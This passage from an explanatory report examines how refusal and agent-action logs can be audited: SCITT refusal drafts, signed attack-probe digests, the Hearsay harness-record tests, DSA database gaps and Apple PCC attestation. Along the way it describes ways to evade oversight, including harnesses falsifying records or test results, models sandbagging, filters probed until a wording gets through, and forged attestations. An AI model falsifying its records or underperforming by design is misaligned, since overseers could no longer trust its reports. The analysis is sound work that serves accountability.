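An operator that registers everything and later wants to hide some of it is in a weaker position. Suppose the operator registers all 2,000 records from the 1,000 requests, one attempt and one outcome per request. When a regulator asks for the file a month later, the operator removes the 20 embarrassing attempts and their outcomes and hands over the remaining 1,960 records. Every attempt in the file still has an outcome, but the transparency service's log holds 2,000 records, so a regulator who compares the two will notice. The service can't quietly delete the missing 40 either, because its log is append-only.

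The regulator therefore has to check the number of records as well as the balance between attempts and outcomes. An example in the January version of the draft, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (2026), shows how easily someone could overlook the number of records. It describes an evidence file with 145,000 attempts, 140,000 generations, 4,500 denials and 500 errors, and marks the completeness rule as satisfied. Those attempts and outcomes add up to 290,000 records, but the example gives the total as 150,000. This is probably a slip in an illustration, but the same discrepancy in a real file would need an explanation.

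### When registration happens

The operator has to create each ATTEMPT before the safety check, but it can register the record later. For the simplest deployments, Kamimura suggests keeping records locally and registering them once a day. By then, the operator knows how every request that day turned out and can drop the 20 bad pairs before anyone outside has seen them.

For deployments that need the most assurance, the draft suggests registration within seconds. Even this may be too slow to show that the ATTEMPT came before the refusal. In an example from the January version, the refusal follows the attempt by 50 milliseconds, but *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) notes that a log may take many seconds or longer to finish registering a statement. The timestamps don't prove which came first, because the operator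 writes them. The order of the log entries doesn't prove it either, since SCITT doesn't guarantee that statements appear in the order issuers made them.

The operator could prove the order by waiting for the inclusion proof before starting the safety check. The January version describes the steps in this order, but version 04 doesn't require it. Users would also have to wait several seconds for each answer. Certificate Transparency logs reply faster by signing a promise to add the entry later, but under SCITT, a service may not release its proof until it has registered the statement.

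An operator handling a billion requests a day would also produce two billion records, or about 23,000 every second. Registering them in batches is more practical but gives the operator more time to choose which records to include.

### Logs that balance but mislead

The completeness rule counts outcomes without checking whether they are true. The operator in the example could publish any of these logs, and all of them balance:

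| What the operator does | Attempts = denials + generations + errors | Refusal rate | What could contradict the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs everything correctly | 1,000 = 50 + 940 + 10 | 5.0% | Nothing |
| Never registers the 20 wrong answers | 980 = 50 + 920 + 10 | 5.1% | An independent count of requests |
| Logs the 20 wrong answers as refusals | 1,000 = 70 + 920 + 10 | 7.0% | Signed copies of the answers |
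| Logs 40 refusals as technical errors | 1,000 = 10 + 940 + 50 | 1.0% | Signed copies of the refusals |
| Invents 50 refused requests | 1,050 = 100 + 940 + 10 | 9.5% | A reliable count of real requests |

An operator might log refusals as errors by accident. OpenAI's API returns some policy blocks as errors, and a programmer who sorted outcomes by response type could easily file them under ERROR. The draft defines an ERROR as a system failure, not a policy decision, so these entries would be wrong, but no one could tell from the totals.

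Other outcomes don't fit any of the three labels well. If a classifier blocks a request and a weaker model then answers it, the operator can't record both a DENY and a GENERATE, because the rule allows only one outcome per attempt. Recording GENERATE leaves the refusal out of the count, while recording DENY and opening a second attempt for the weaker model counts one user request as two. The draft doesn't specify which to choose, so operators that chose differently would publish refusal rates that aren't comparable.

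Partial answers raise the same difficulty, because an answer that the operator has deliberately weakened would presumably count as an ordinary GENERATE. Operators may add their own fields to the records and could use them to report fallbacks and changes to the model, but the draft doesn't require this.

### Who holds the proof

The draft recommends that the operator keep the inclusion proofs. An inclusion proof exists only once a record is in the log, so the operator can use it to show that it logged a refusal, but nobody can use it to show that a refusal is missing. In Victoria, Omar took his signed receipt home and could use it as evidence against the authority if his vote never appeared on the public list. Ruth, however, has nothing to show a regulator if the operator never registers her request.

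The January version defined a "Refusal Receipt", which the operator would send to the user along with the refusal. Ruth could have used it to appeal or to prove to others that the system had refused her request. Version 02, dated one day later, doesn't define the receipt, and neither does version 04. Kamimura's notes on the changes in version 02 don't mention it.

Restoring the receipt would help only a little. The operator would create it last, after logging the refusal, so an operator that wanted to hide a refusal could choose not to send one. The receipt also covered only refusals, so none of the 20 people who received prohibited answers would have had one. These people have evidence that the model answered requests it should have refused, but they are unlikely to complain and may prefer that nobody investigates, because they got what they asked for. A voter whose ballot goes missing has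 more reason to speak up.

Ruth could still hash her own prompt and search the log for it, if the operator or the transparency service let her. The draft recommends restricting and slowing searches to make prompts harder to guess, but these limits would also hinder Ruth. A clash attack would also work, because the hash doesn't include a random number from the user's software. The operator could register a popular prompt once, and everyone who had sent it would take that record for their own unless they also compared the recorded times.

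Auditors would have a better chance of detecting missing records if they sent test requests. If their tests made up 5% of the prohibited requests that the model answered, the chance that at least one of the 20 missing from the log was theirs would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This assumes that the operator couldn't recognize the tests and that the auditors could search the log.

Published images offer another way to check for missing records. A GENERATE record can include a hash of the output, and the January version suggests linking such records to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about an image's origin to the file. If someone found an image online whose C2PA data named the operator's model, and the log contained no matching hash, the operator would have to explain why. For a service like Grok, which posted its images in public, outsiders could check millions of outputs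 this way. But the output hash is optional, and editing or compressing an image changes its hash, so a missing match would prove an omission only if the operator had committed to hashing every output and the file was unaltered.

### What the draft leaves to trust

Kamimura assumes that the operator is "partially trusted", which means it is expected to log its decisions but may have bugs or be attacked. End-to-end verifiable voting doesn't require even that much trust, but Kamimura's rule is still useful against accidents. If a bug in the logging code dropped every partial refusal after the attempt was registered, the log would contain thousands of attempts without outcomes, and an outsider could notice the problem before the operator did.

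The draft explicitly does not protect against a system that bypasses logging altogether. It mentions attestation, which shows what software a server is running, as a possible outside remedy, but adds that attestation alone wouldn't show that the operator had logged every request.

It also offers no protection if the operator and the transparency service work together. The two could be parts of the same company, as they seem to be in the SCITT architecture's examples, where the statement comes from "software.vendor.example" and the inclusion proof from "transparency.vendor.example". Kamimura suggests registering records with several services and having auditors compare the hashes they receive. This would make it harder to show different logs to different people, but it wouldn't reveal a request that the operator never sent to any service.

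A genuine record establishes only that the operator claimed to have refused something at a certain time, not that the refusal was right. An auditor who drew a random sample from the log would find hashes instead of requests, because the format excludes prompt text to avoid collecting harmful material. The audit would work only if the operator kept the text elsewhere, so that the auditor could hash each prompt and check it against the log before judging the decision.

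Nobody outside Kamimura's organization, the VeritasChain Standards Organization, is known to have implemented the format. VeritasChain has published a proof of concept for a related specification, but nobody has assessed it against this draft. According to version 04 of the draft, no court, regulator or auditor has accepted one of the evidence files, which Kamimura described in January as "court-admissible".

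### Sabey's signed records of attacks

Sabey's draft is about agent-governance systems, which decide what autonomous AI agents may do and keep a ledger of the changes they permit. Companies buy these systems mainly to block certain actions, but an ordinary ledger doesn't show which actions were blocked.

Sabey's solution is for the operator to run a published set of attacks, called probes, against the system. In one of them, the attacker tries to push through an illegal amendment. If the attack succeeded, the ledger would contain an event called "AmendmentRatified". The operator then publishes a signed document, called a refusal digest, which contains for each probe:

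- a description of the attack and of the guard that should stop it
- the exact error message that the system returned
- the events that would have appeared if the attack had succeeded
- the complete ledger of the attempt.

Anyone with the operator's public key can check the digest offline. The checking program confirms the signature, recalculates the hash of every event, looks for forbidden events in the ledger of each refused probe, and recounts the totals.

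A digest can pass these checks even if the system failed a probe. If the system stopped 11 of 12 attacks, an accurate digest records the twelfth as an "unexpected pass" and is still valid. A buyer who wants to know whether the system blocked every attack must also compare the two totals.

It is usually hard to prove from a log that something didn't happen. Sabey can do it for a probe because each one runs on a fresh, isolated copy of the system, so the ledger covers the whole attempt and would record any successful amendment. This doesn't work well for an image service, which could send Tomas his picture without recording anything. An auditor could therefore conclude very little from a missing GENERATE record.

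### How the seed stops replays

A dishonest operator could run the probes once, get a clean result and republish the same ledger under new dates. Version 0.2 of Sabey's digest format prevents this by including a seed, a 32-byte value that should be new for each run. A fixed formula uses the seed to set the ID numbers in the probe's setup and the order of any steps that could happen in either order. The checking program repeats this calculation. If the operator puts Monday's ledger into Tuesday's digest, the check fails because the ledger's ID numbers don't match Tuesday's seed.

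The attacks never change. If they did, Sabey argues, readers would know that the operator had attacked something but not what. But the developers know every attack in advance and could build a system that blocks those and little else.

The operator also chooses the seed. Sabey argues that the operator gains nothing by choosing cleverly, since the system must refuse the attacks whatever the seed is. But an operator that picks its own seeds can prepare a year's worth of weekly digests in one afternoon and date them as it likes. Sabey recommends deriving each seed from the previous digest, which makes it hard to remove or replace a digest later. The operator could still prepare the whole chain at once, because it writes every digest. Registering each digest with a transparency service would show that it existed by a certain date, but not that the run was recent. Showing that would require taking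 the seed from something nobody could predict, like the dice rolls in Texas's audit.

An operator that controls the keys for both the digest and the ledger has a more basic way to cheat. It could calculate the right ID numbers for a new seed and write a clean ledger by hand, without attacking anything. It might not even need the ledger's key, because the format makes signatures on individual events optional. Sabey suggests that readers check the ledger's key separately from the digest's, which would make forgery harder if different people controlled the two keys.

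### What remains the operator's word

The main limitation, which Sabey acknowledges, is that the operator vouches for its own tests. A valid digest shows that nobody has altered the document since the operator signed it, that the forbidden events are absent from the ledgers, and that the ledgers match the seed. It doesn't show who ran the probes or which build (version of the software) they tested, so an operator could probe a carefully configured copy and give its customers a laxer one. It also gives no information about other attacks or how the system behaved between runs.

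Unlike the voters in a Benaloh challenge, the operator tests its own system, with questions it already knows, at times it chooses. Sabey envisages later versions in which an independent party runs or witnesses the probes and countersigns the digest, and the digest identifies the build. Those changes would address the two biggest gaps, but the current format doesn't include them.

Sabey's format seems closer to practical use than Kamimura's. According to Sabey, it came out of a working system on which the probes run regularly, and it has a public collection of valid and forged digests that programmers can use to test their checking software. Kamimura describes the two drafts as complementary, since one covers requests for content and the other actions by agents, but does not define how to connect their records.

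### Where the drafts stand at the IETF

Kamimura's draft (version 04, October 24, 2026) expires in April 2027 and Sabey's (version 02, July 21, 2026) expires in January 2027, unless they are renewed. By contrast, the reference APIs that Kamimura's draft uses for registration have been through the SCITT working group and are waiting for publication as a proposed standard.

The working group's charter may make it harder to adopt a format for refusals. The IETF lists defining data formats for the content of statements and preventing authenticated issuers from making false claims as non-goals for the group. Kamimura rewrote version 02 to define what the records mean and leave the encoding open, and thanks the group for feedback on this distinction and on its charter's scope. Sabey names only one reviewer, Iman Schrock, who has written a related draft on authorizing agents' actions.

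Neither draft appears by name on the IETF's agenda for the working group's July 2026 session in Vienna. The longest item, at 23 minutes, was a discussion of the group's future.

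## Records kept by a second party: the Hearsay tests and the EU moderation database

Kamimura's completeness rule and a random sample like Texas's can both give a false result if an operator leaves requests out of its log and supplies the only count of them. To catch this, auditors need a second writer, a party outside the operator's control that keeps its own record of the same events. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a second writer makes for AI agents that work on software.

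### Records that only one program writes

In an AI agent, a program called a harness sends the model its task, runs the commands the model generates, returns the results and writes a record of the run. If something goes wrong, an investigator usually has only that record.

Dai and colleagues had a language model search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. It found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but only the framework wrote to it, and the other 13 had no such log. A model from another company also found none and agreed with the first on 15 of the 16 verdicts.

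The easiest protection to add is a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it, as in an append-only log. The Hearsay tests added one to a harness called aider and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. It was working correctly, because a hash chain detects changes made after a record is written, and these records were false from the start and never changed.

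Records can also have gaps that nobody intended. The harness SWE-agent accepts one command at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single command, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models tested, records from 19 of 28 runs looked complete but lacked commands that the model had sent.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records, after adjusting their method until the changes were hard to spot, and showed the originals and the altered copies to different readers. Two of the three AI readers noticed 49% of the alterations. The third noticed 85%, but also called 42% of the originals altered. Volunteers, judging in groups of three, noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. An auditor who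 looked through an operator's log for signs of tampering would probably miss many alterations too.

### Comparing the record with a ledger

The researchers therefore kept a ledger outside the harness, at two points the harness could not avoid. One part recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other recorded which programs the harness started and which files it changed.

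A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the record was an invention or a changed entry. Each record format needed a short set of rules for splitting it into entries, plus exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

In the main test, Dai and colleagues set all the rules before the first run. Three harnesses completed 84 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the researchers altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changed entries and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing commands in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those commands.

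In a less successful earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exemptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last output of a run never goes back to the model, so that part of the ledger had no copy of it. After the researchers had seen the records and added exemptions, only one false alarm remained. Auditors of an AI operator should expect to add exemptions in the same way, and would have to be careful about letting the operator suggest them.

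Even a low rate of false alarms could be a problem for a large service. There were none in 84 records, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. If a comparison wrongly flagged 1% of a million requests, someone would have to investigate 10,000 disputes.

The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add inventions that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of them passed, because the comparison checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. Reusing a sentence this way resembles a clash attack. A stricter comparison, which let each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records in one format.

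A harness can falsify the results it shows the model as well as its own record. In 14 runs, researchers set a harness to change any failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the part of the ledger that recorded model traffic contained the same false result. The other part recorded the test program's exit code, which shows success or failure, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

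These results depend on an honest second writer that the harness cannot bypass. In the main test, all traffic leaving each run's network had to pass through the program that kept the ledger. Whoever runs the test environment could still rewrite the ledger, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the AI provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger.

That last check would not work for refusals. These tests used the AI company's records to check the customer's software, but an audit of refusals has to check the AI company itself. It would have to rely on the customer's software for records, and SWE-agent's missing replies show that those records may not be reliable.

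### Two worlds with the same log

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that in some situations no method of reading the records could support an operator's claim. For a claim to be checkable, they say, it must name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" names none of these, so it cannot be checked.

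The verdict is that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. A sound rule never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Their proof concerns agents, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose an image service claims that it refused every request in November to undress someone in a photo. Its log shows two such requests, both refused. This log is compatible with two worlds:

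- In one world, the service received only those two requests, so the claim is true.
- In the other, Tomas also sent a request. The service made the picture and left his request out of the log, so the claim is false.

The log is the same in both worlds, so an auditor who reads only the log and follows a fixed rule must reach the same verdict in both. That verdict can't be "supported", which would be wrong in the world with Tomas's picture, or "contradicted", which would be wrong in the world without it. The only sound verdict is "undecidable". Basin and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about a voter who says the authority ignored his ballot.

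More generally, suppose that someone could always add a violation without changing any record written by anyone other than the audited party. Then no sound rule can ever return "supported". If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If it is true, one hidden violation would make it false but leave the same records, so the rule would still return "supported". Signing the log, chaining its entries or leaving a hash with an outsider makes no difference, because Tomas's request never entered the log.

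A record kept by a second party can distinguish the two worlds. If Tomas's employer sends all its AI traffic through its own gateway, a server that passes requests on and records them, the gateway has an entry for Tomas's request in only one of the worlds.

### Why one violation can be enough

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment before an AI agent sends it outside the firm. The mail gateway shows that the agent sent one to a press address, but the approval server has no record of its approval. This email refutes the claim that every such email in March complied with the policy, even if the records of other emails are lost.

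But the server's record must be complete for the relevant period, because the violation is the absence of an approval. In another of their examples, the firm lost an hour of that record while moving data. The lost hour might have included an approval for an email sent then, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable".

How hard it is to refute a claim about refusals depends on the kind of claim. Tomas's picture is evidence in itself, so one copy signed by the operator would refute the claim that the service refused every such request. Without a signature, the operator could say Tomas made the picture elsewhere. To refute the claim that a safety check ran on every request, an auditor would have to prove that a check was missing, which would require a complete record of the checks that only the operator has.

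The proof covers claims about every action. A claim that an operator answered at most 1% of prohibited requests can be true despite some exceptions. If the log shows a million prohibited requests, all refused, the claim would be false only if the operator had hidden about 10,100 or more answers to prohibited requests. An independent record that ruled out that many hidden answers could let auditors support the claim, even if the record missed a few requests.

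Zhao and colleagues also assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that the second writer's records are accurate. An AI operator has a reason to invent harmless requests, since they lower its reported failure rate. The impossibility result would still hold, because inventing entries only gives the operator more ways to mislead. But auditors would need to check each set of records against the other, as Dai and colleagues did. The proof shows what is necessary for an audit, but Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on a real system.

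### The EU's database of moderation decisions

A similar public log already exists for social media and other online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted content, and to send a version of each explanation to the DSA Transparency Database. A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's site lists 3.8 billion entries from the preceding 180 days. Older entries disappear from the search page but stay in the daily downloads, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

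The Commission hosts the database, but the platforms write the entries. Large platforms must also publish transparency reports with totals. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million entries from eight platforms. For decisions that platforms made on their own initiative because someone had broken their terms, the two counts should roughly agree:

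| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
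| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Wrong labels alone can't explain some of the largest gaps. LinkedIn filed only 180,000 entries of any kind and Snapchat 2.45 million, far fewer than the number of decisions of this one kind in their own reports. X filed 220,000, nearly all about AI-generated media. Since the database opened, X has filed only entries about illegal content, which may mean it interprets the duty more narrowly than other platforms do.

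Snapchat's figures differ in the opposite direction for decisions that followed a notice of illegal content from an ordinary user or organization. The database lists 1,755,538 of these decisions, while Snapchat's report lists 2,961. Trujillo and colleagues caution that such gaps could come from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the law, and that the published data can't show which.

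Platforms also filed many entries late, although the law requires them to file "without undue delay". X filed nothing on 52 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. TikTok's was 17.6 days. Delays like these in a refusal log would give an operator weeks to decide which requests to include.

Late filing may explain some of the differences that *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and De Bruijn, 2025) found between Instagram's own reports and the database in the number of closed accounts. In the first reporting period, Instagram reported 15.4 million closures and the database listed 9.0 million. In the second, the figures were 18.0 million and 12.6 million. In the third, the database listed more closures than Instagram reported, 23.7 million compared with 18.5 million. Over all three periods the database was about 12% short, compared with 41% in the first period alone. The two sources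 also use different terms, "terminations" and "restrictions", so they may not count quite the same thing.

Platforms' reports and their database entries also disagree about how the platforms made their decisions. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), a study of the database's first 100 days, found that TikTok described 45% of its removals of ordinary content as automatic in its report and 95% in the database, over partly overlapping periods. X reported that software had made many of its decisions, but its database entries mentioned no automation. Trujillo and colleagues found that two years later, nearly all of X's entries still mentioned none.

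These comparisons show that at least one of a platform's two accounts is wrong, incomplete or based on different definitions, but not which account is closer to the truth. A match is also only weak evidence of accuracy, since Facebook may produce both counts from the same internal records. If it left a decision out of those records, both counts would miss it.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between checking reports for coherence and checking them for accuracy. To check accuracy, it proposes using the DSA's data-access rules to obtain the moderated posts, work out what the entries should contain, and compare that with what the platform filed. This is still a proposal. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025) notes that platforms don't let outsiders see the data behind their reports, and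 Trujillo and colleagues also had to rely on the platforms' own figures.

Users could provide another check, because they know when a platform has removed their posts. Liz Carolan, an Instagram user in Dublin, authorized the German civil rights group GFF to complain to the Irish regulator. In the complaint, GFF alleges that Instagram systematically fails to explain its decisions adequately. But Trujillo and colleagues point out that the entries in the database can't be linked directly to particular users or posts. This protects privacy, but it also prevents Carolan from looking up her own case, as Omar does with his vVote receipt. An entry number known only to the platform and the affected user might have let users find their own cases while still protecting their privacy.

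### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, an amendment of July 2026 set this duty to start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

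Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the product or use, so a general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it can refuse requests. A system that an employer uses to screen job applicants, however, will have to be able to record events. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A log that only the operator writes could therefore meet the requirement and still leave a claim about refusals undecidable. They recommend that future standards require a named second writer for each important type of action and routine comparisons between the two records.

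### Who could be the second writer

Four parties or tools could plausibly keep a second record of AI requests.

| Second writer | What it could record | Independence from the operator | How it could help hide a violation | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own software | One user's requests and replies | Good, unless the operator wrote the software | A user who got a prohibited answer may delete the record | Someone with access to the device could read the record |
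| A business customer's gateway | Requests and replies from all of a company's staff | Fairly good, since the customer runs it | The company may want to hide its own staff's requests | The employer could read what employees ask |
| A cloud host that rents servers to the operator | The number, timing and size of encrypted messages | Limited, because the operator is a valuable customer | The host could change its records to keep the operator's business | The host could see patterns of use, or the text if it had the key |
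| A billing meter | The number of calls and the amount of text charged for | Poor if the operator runs it | The operator could leave a call out of both the bill and the log | The bill could show when and how heavily each customer used the service |

Software on the user's device can record the exact request and reply, including any notice of a refusal or fallback. But each copy records only one user's exchanges, and those records won't convince anyone else unless the operator has signed them.

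A business gateway is probably the most useful of the four. It can read both sides of every exchange, and a company can block other routes to the service, as Dai and colleagues did in their test. Many companies could keep records of these exchanges without telling the operator. If 10% of customers kept them, and the operator hid 30 wrong answers sent to 30 different customers, the chance that at least one of those 30 had a record would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. That customer would still have to compare its record with the operator's log and be willing to report the result.

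Some companies wouldn't be willing to share gateway records with auditors. If an employee used an AI system to write malware, the employer and the operator might both prefer that nobody found out. Gateways also don't record requests from people who use the service at home. If gateways recorded 300,000 of a million requests, auditors could check claims about those 300,000, but an operator that recognized gateway traffic could handle it more carefully than the rest.

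Cloud hosts would cover far more traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, discusses earlier proposals for companies that rent out computing power to keep records for AI regulators, and argues that the idea also suits individual AI requests, although nobody has worked out how to apply it to so many of them. A host that can't decrypt the traffic could roughly count messages, which might reveal that an operator had left out a tenth of its requests, but it couldn't tell a refusal from a short answer. In the image service example, Tomas could send the same request in both worlds and receive a refusal in one and a picture in the other. If the encrypted replies were the same size, the host's records would be identical.

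Letting the host decrypt the traffic would solve this, but would give another large company everything users ask. Ansari notes that monitoring each request, unlike monitoring a model's training, directly affects users' privacy. Ansari also rates 20 methods for overseeing AI systems in use and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial operation. Those 15 methods are that ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates.

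An operator has more reason to keep complete billing records than other logs, because it loses money if it leaves out a call it could charge for. But if it doesn't charge for refusals, it can leave them out without losing money. A company's bill also can't independently confirm its log, because the company writes both, just as a platform writes both its database entries and its transparency report. Billing records help only if customers keep their own counts, and those counts still wouldn't show whether an answer broke the rules.

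A separate company paid to keep the second record might not be independent either if the operator could replace it. The DSA requires large platforms to hire outside auditors. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X did not keep FTI Consulting, whose first audit had been relatively critical, while the other platforms kept their auditors. X may have had reasons other than the criticism, but a company that records refusals would be more likely to stay independent if a regulator or a group of customers chose and paid it.

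How much privacy is lost depends on how much the second party keeps. In the main Hearsay test, the ledger had to be slightly larger than the records it checked, so it was in effect another full copy. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only what the decision rule needs. For a refusal, a gateway could give auditors the time, the outcome and a hash made with a secret random number. The customer would keep the text and reveal it only if auditors selected that request.

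None of the four can observe what the operator's servers do between receiving a request and sending the reply. In the Hearsay tests, the second writer detected the harness's false reports because it had also recorded which programs ran and how they ended. A gateway could prove that Ruth received a poor answer labeled "Fable 5", but not whether the operator had changed her prompt or weakened the model before it replied.

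## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: checking which software handled a request

Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a server is running, can provide some of the evidence that a customer's gateway can't. Apple has used it since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

Apple built PCC to protect privacy. It wanted researchers to be able to check that its servers delete what users send, so that users wouldn't have to rely on Apple's promise. An AI operator could use the same method to show which filter and model handled a request.

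### How a phone decides whether to send a request

Suppose Ruth asks her iPhone for something that needs a larger model. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the request then goes through these steps:

1. Apple has already added a measurement of the server software, in effect a hash, to a public append-only log. It also publishes the software itself for researchers to examine.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware allows only code that Apple has signed. Nobody can add or change code while the server is running.
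3. The server provides an attestation with its measurements and a public key. The matching private key can't leave the server's security chip.
4. Ruth's phone compares the measurements with the log. If they don't match a listed release, the phone doesn't send the request.
5. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it.
6. The server answers and deletes the request.

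Most voters never look for their ballots after casting them, but Ruth's phone checks the log every time, before sending any data. This takes little work because the log lists software releases, which are few, rather than individual requests.

The phone may still send requests to software that no outsider has seen, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it. Researchers get the compiled programs but only part of the source code, which slows their work.

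Apple also tries to keep its own data centers from singling people out. Another company runs a relay that hides Ruth's internet address, and her request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify her. The machines that assign requests to servers can read which model she needs, but not who she is or what she asked.

### PCC on other companies' hardware

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. In June, Apple announced that it would also run PCC on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA's AI chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple still controls the software and that its devices will trust only software Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

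This changes whom users have to trust. In the original design, Apple made the chips, certified the servers and wrote the software, so users relied on Apple's own hardware to expose any misconduct by Apple. On Google Cloud, at least two independent vendors must vouch for the software on any component that could leak user data. Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the Google hardware in the system.

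Other companies have built similar services. In 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google announced Private AI Compute. Google Cloud says it wants to make this kind of protection widely available to its customers, which might let smaller AI operators offer attestation without designing their own servers.

### What attestation would add for refusals

If an AI operator put its policy filter, model and logging routine into one published release, and Ruth's software sent data only to servers with an attestation matching that release, she would have evidence that the published versions of all three handled her request.

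With an attested release, an operator couldn't send Ruth an answer and log it as a refusal unless the published code allowed it, because the same program would send the reply and sign the log entry. Researchers could also search the release for any step that edited prompts or steered the model on certain subjects, as Anthropic's hidden limits did in June. When Anthropic denied in November that it weakened answers about AI research at serving time, an attested release would have let outsiders inspect the serving software.

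With attestation, auditors would also know when to repeat their tests. Facchini found that a model's behavior could change while its name stayed the same. If the measurement covered the model's weights and the filter's thresholds, a change to either would appear as a new entry in the log.

PCC's rules would not suit every refusal audit, however. Its servers have no general-purpose logging, and only predefined records and statistics can leave them. They could report that they had refused 50 of 1,000 requests, but an auditor could not read the text of a random sample unless the operator weakened PCC's privacy protections.

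Rules that depend on the customer are also hard to apply under PCC's design. PCC's servers don't know who Ruth is, so they can't treat her differently because of her earlier requests. A commercial operator could send her account history to the attested server with her request, but the operator would be the one writing that history. If it falsely marked her account as risky, the approved filter would correctly apply the rule for risky accounts and refuse her.

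### What can happen outside the attested server

Attestation covers only the requests that reach the server. An operator's app could send questions about chemistry to a different service. Independent software on Ruth's side would prevent this, but the operator could still drop the encrypted request before it reached the server. If the operator couldn't read requests, it couldn't drop them by subject, but it could drop all requests from certain networks or countries.

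The operator also controls the log after the attested program writes it. Suppose the program numbers and signs 1,000 entries, but the operator publishes only the first 940 and says the server then crashed. Auditors would notice if an entry were missing from the middle of the sequence, but they couldn't tell that the last 60 were missing unless a user held a receipt for one of them or someone had kept an independent count of requests.

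If the filter passes a blocked request to a weaker model on another server, that server needs an attestation too. Otherwise Ruth would know which software blocked her request but not which software answered it.

### Approved software with hidden behavior

A release can match the log exactly and still contain a model that gives worse answers than it could. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how it will answer every question. If an operator trained a model to write slow code for AI chips, the attestation would still correctly show that the approved model had run. The same applies to a classifier, which is usually also a trained model.

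Most commercial operators also keep their weights secret. They could publish a hash of the weights, which would show that everyone got the same model, but not what that model does. If they published the filter, attackers could test wordings against their own copy until one got through. An operator might let a few auditors inspect the filter privately, but everyone else would have to trust those auditors.

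Auditors who inspect a model later also need to know that they have the right one. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system that gives each client a short receipt tied to the model, its training data and the client's result. If the client later requests an audit and the owner brings a different model, the receipt reveals the substitution. The audit takes place under encryption-like protections, so the parties don't have to show each other the model or the data. Arc was not designed for chat services, but a receipt like this would stop an operator from secretly replacing a bad filter before an audit.

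### Physical attacks on attestation

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's master keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to keep secrets from someone who measures it while it runs.

Physical attacks published since 2025 have made this a practical concern. Researchers placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory, and observed or altered the data passing through. In some cases they recovered keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could run any software and sign a statement that it was the approved release.

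These attacks require access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not the owner of the data center. In an audit of refusals, the owner may be the party under suspicion. An operator that rents its servers would find it harder to cheat, because it would need the cloud company's help to open them.

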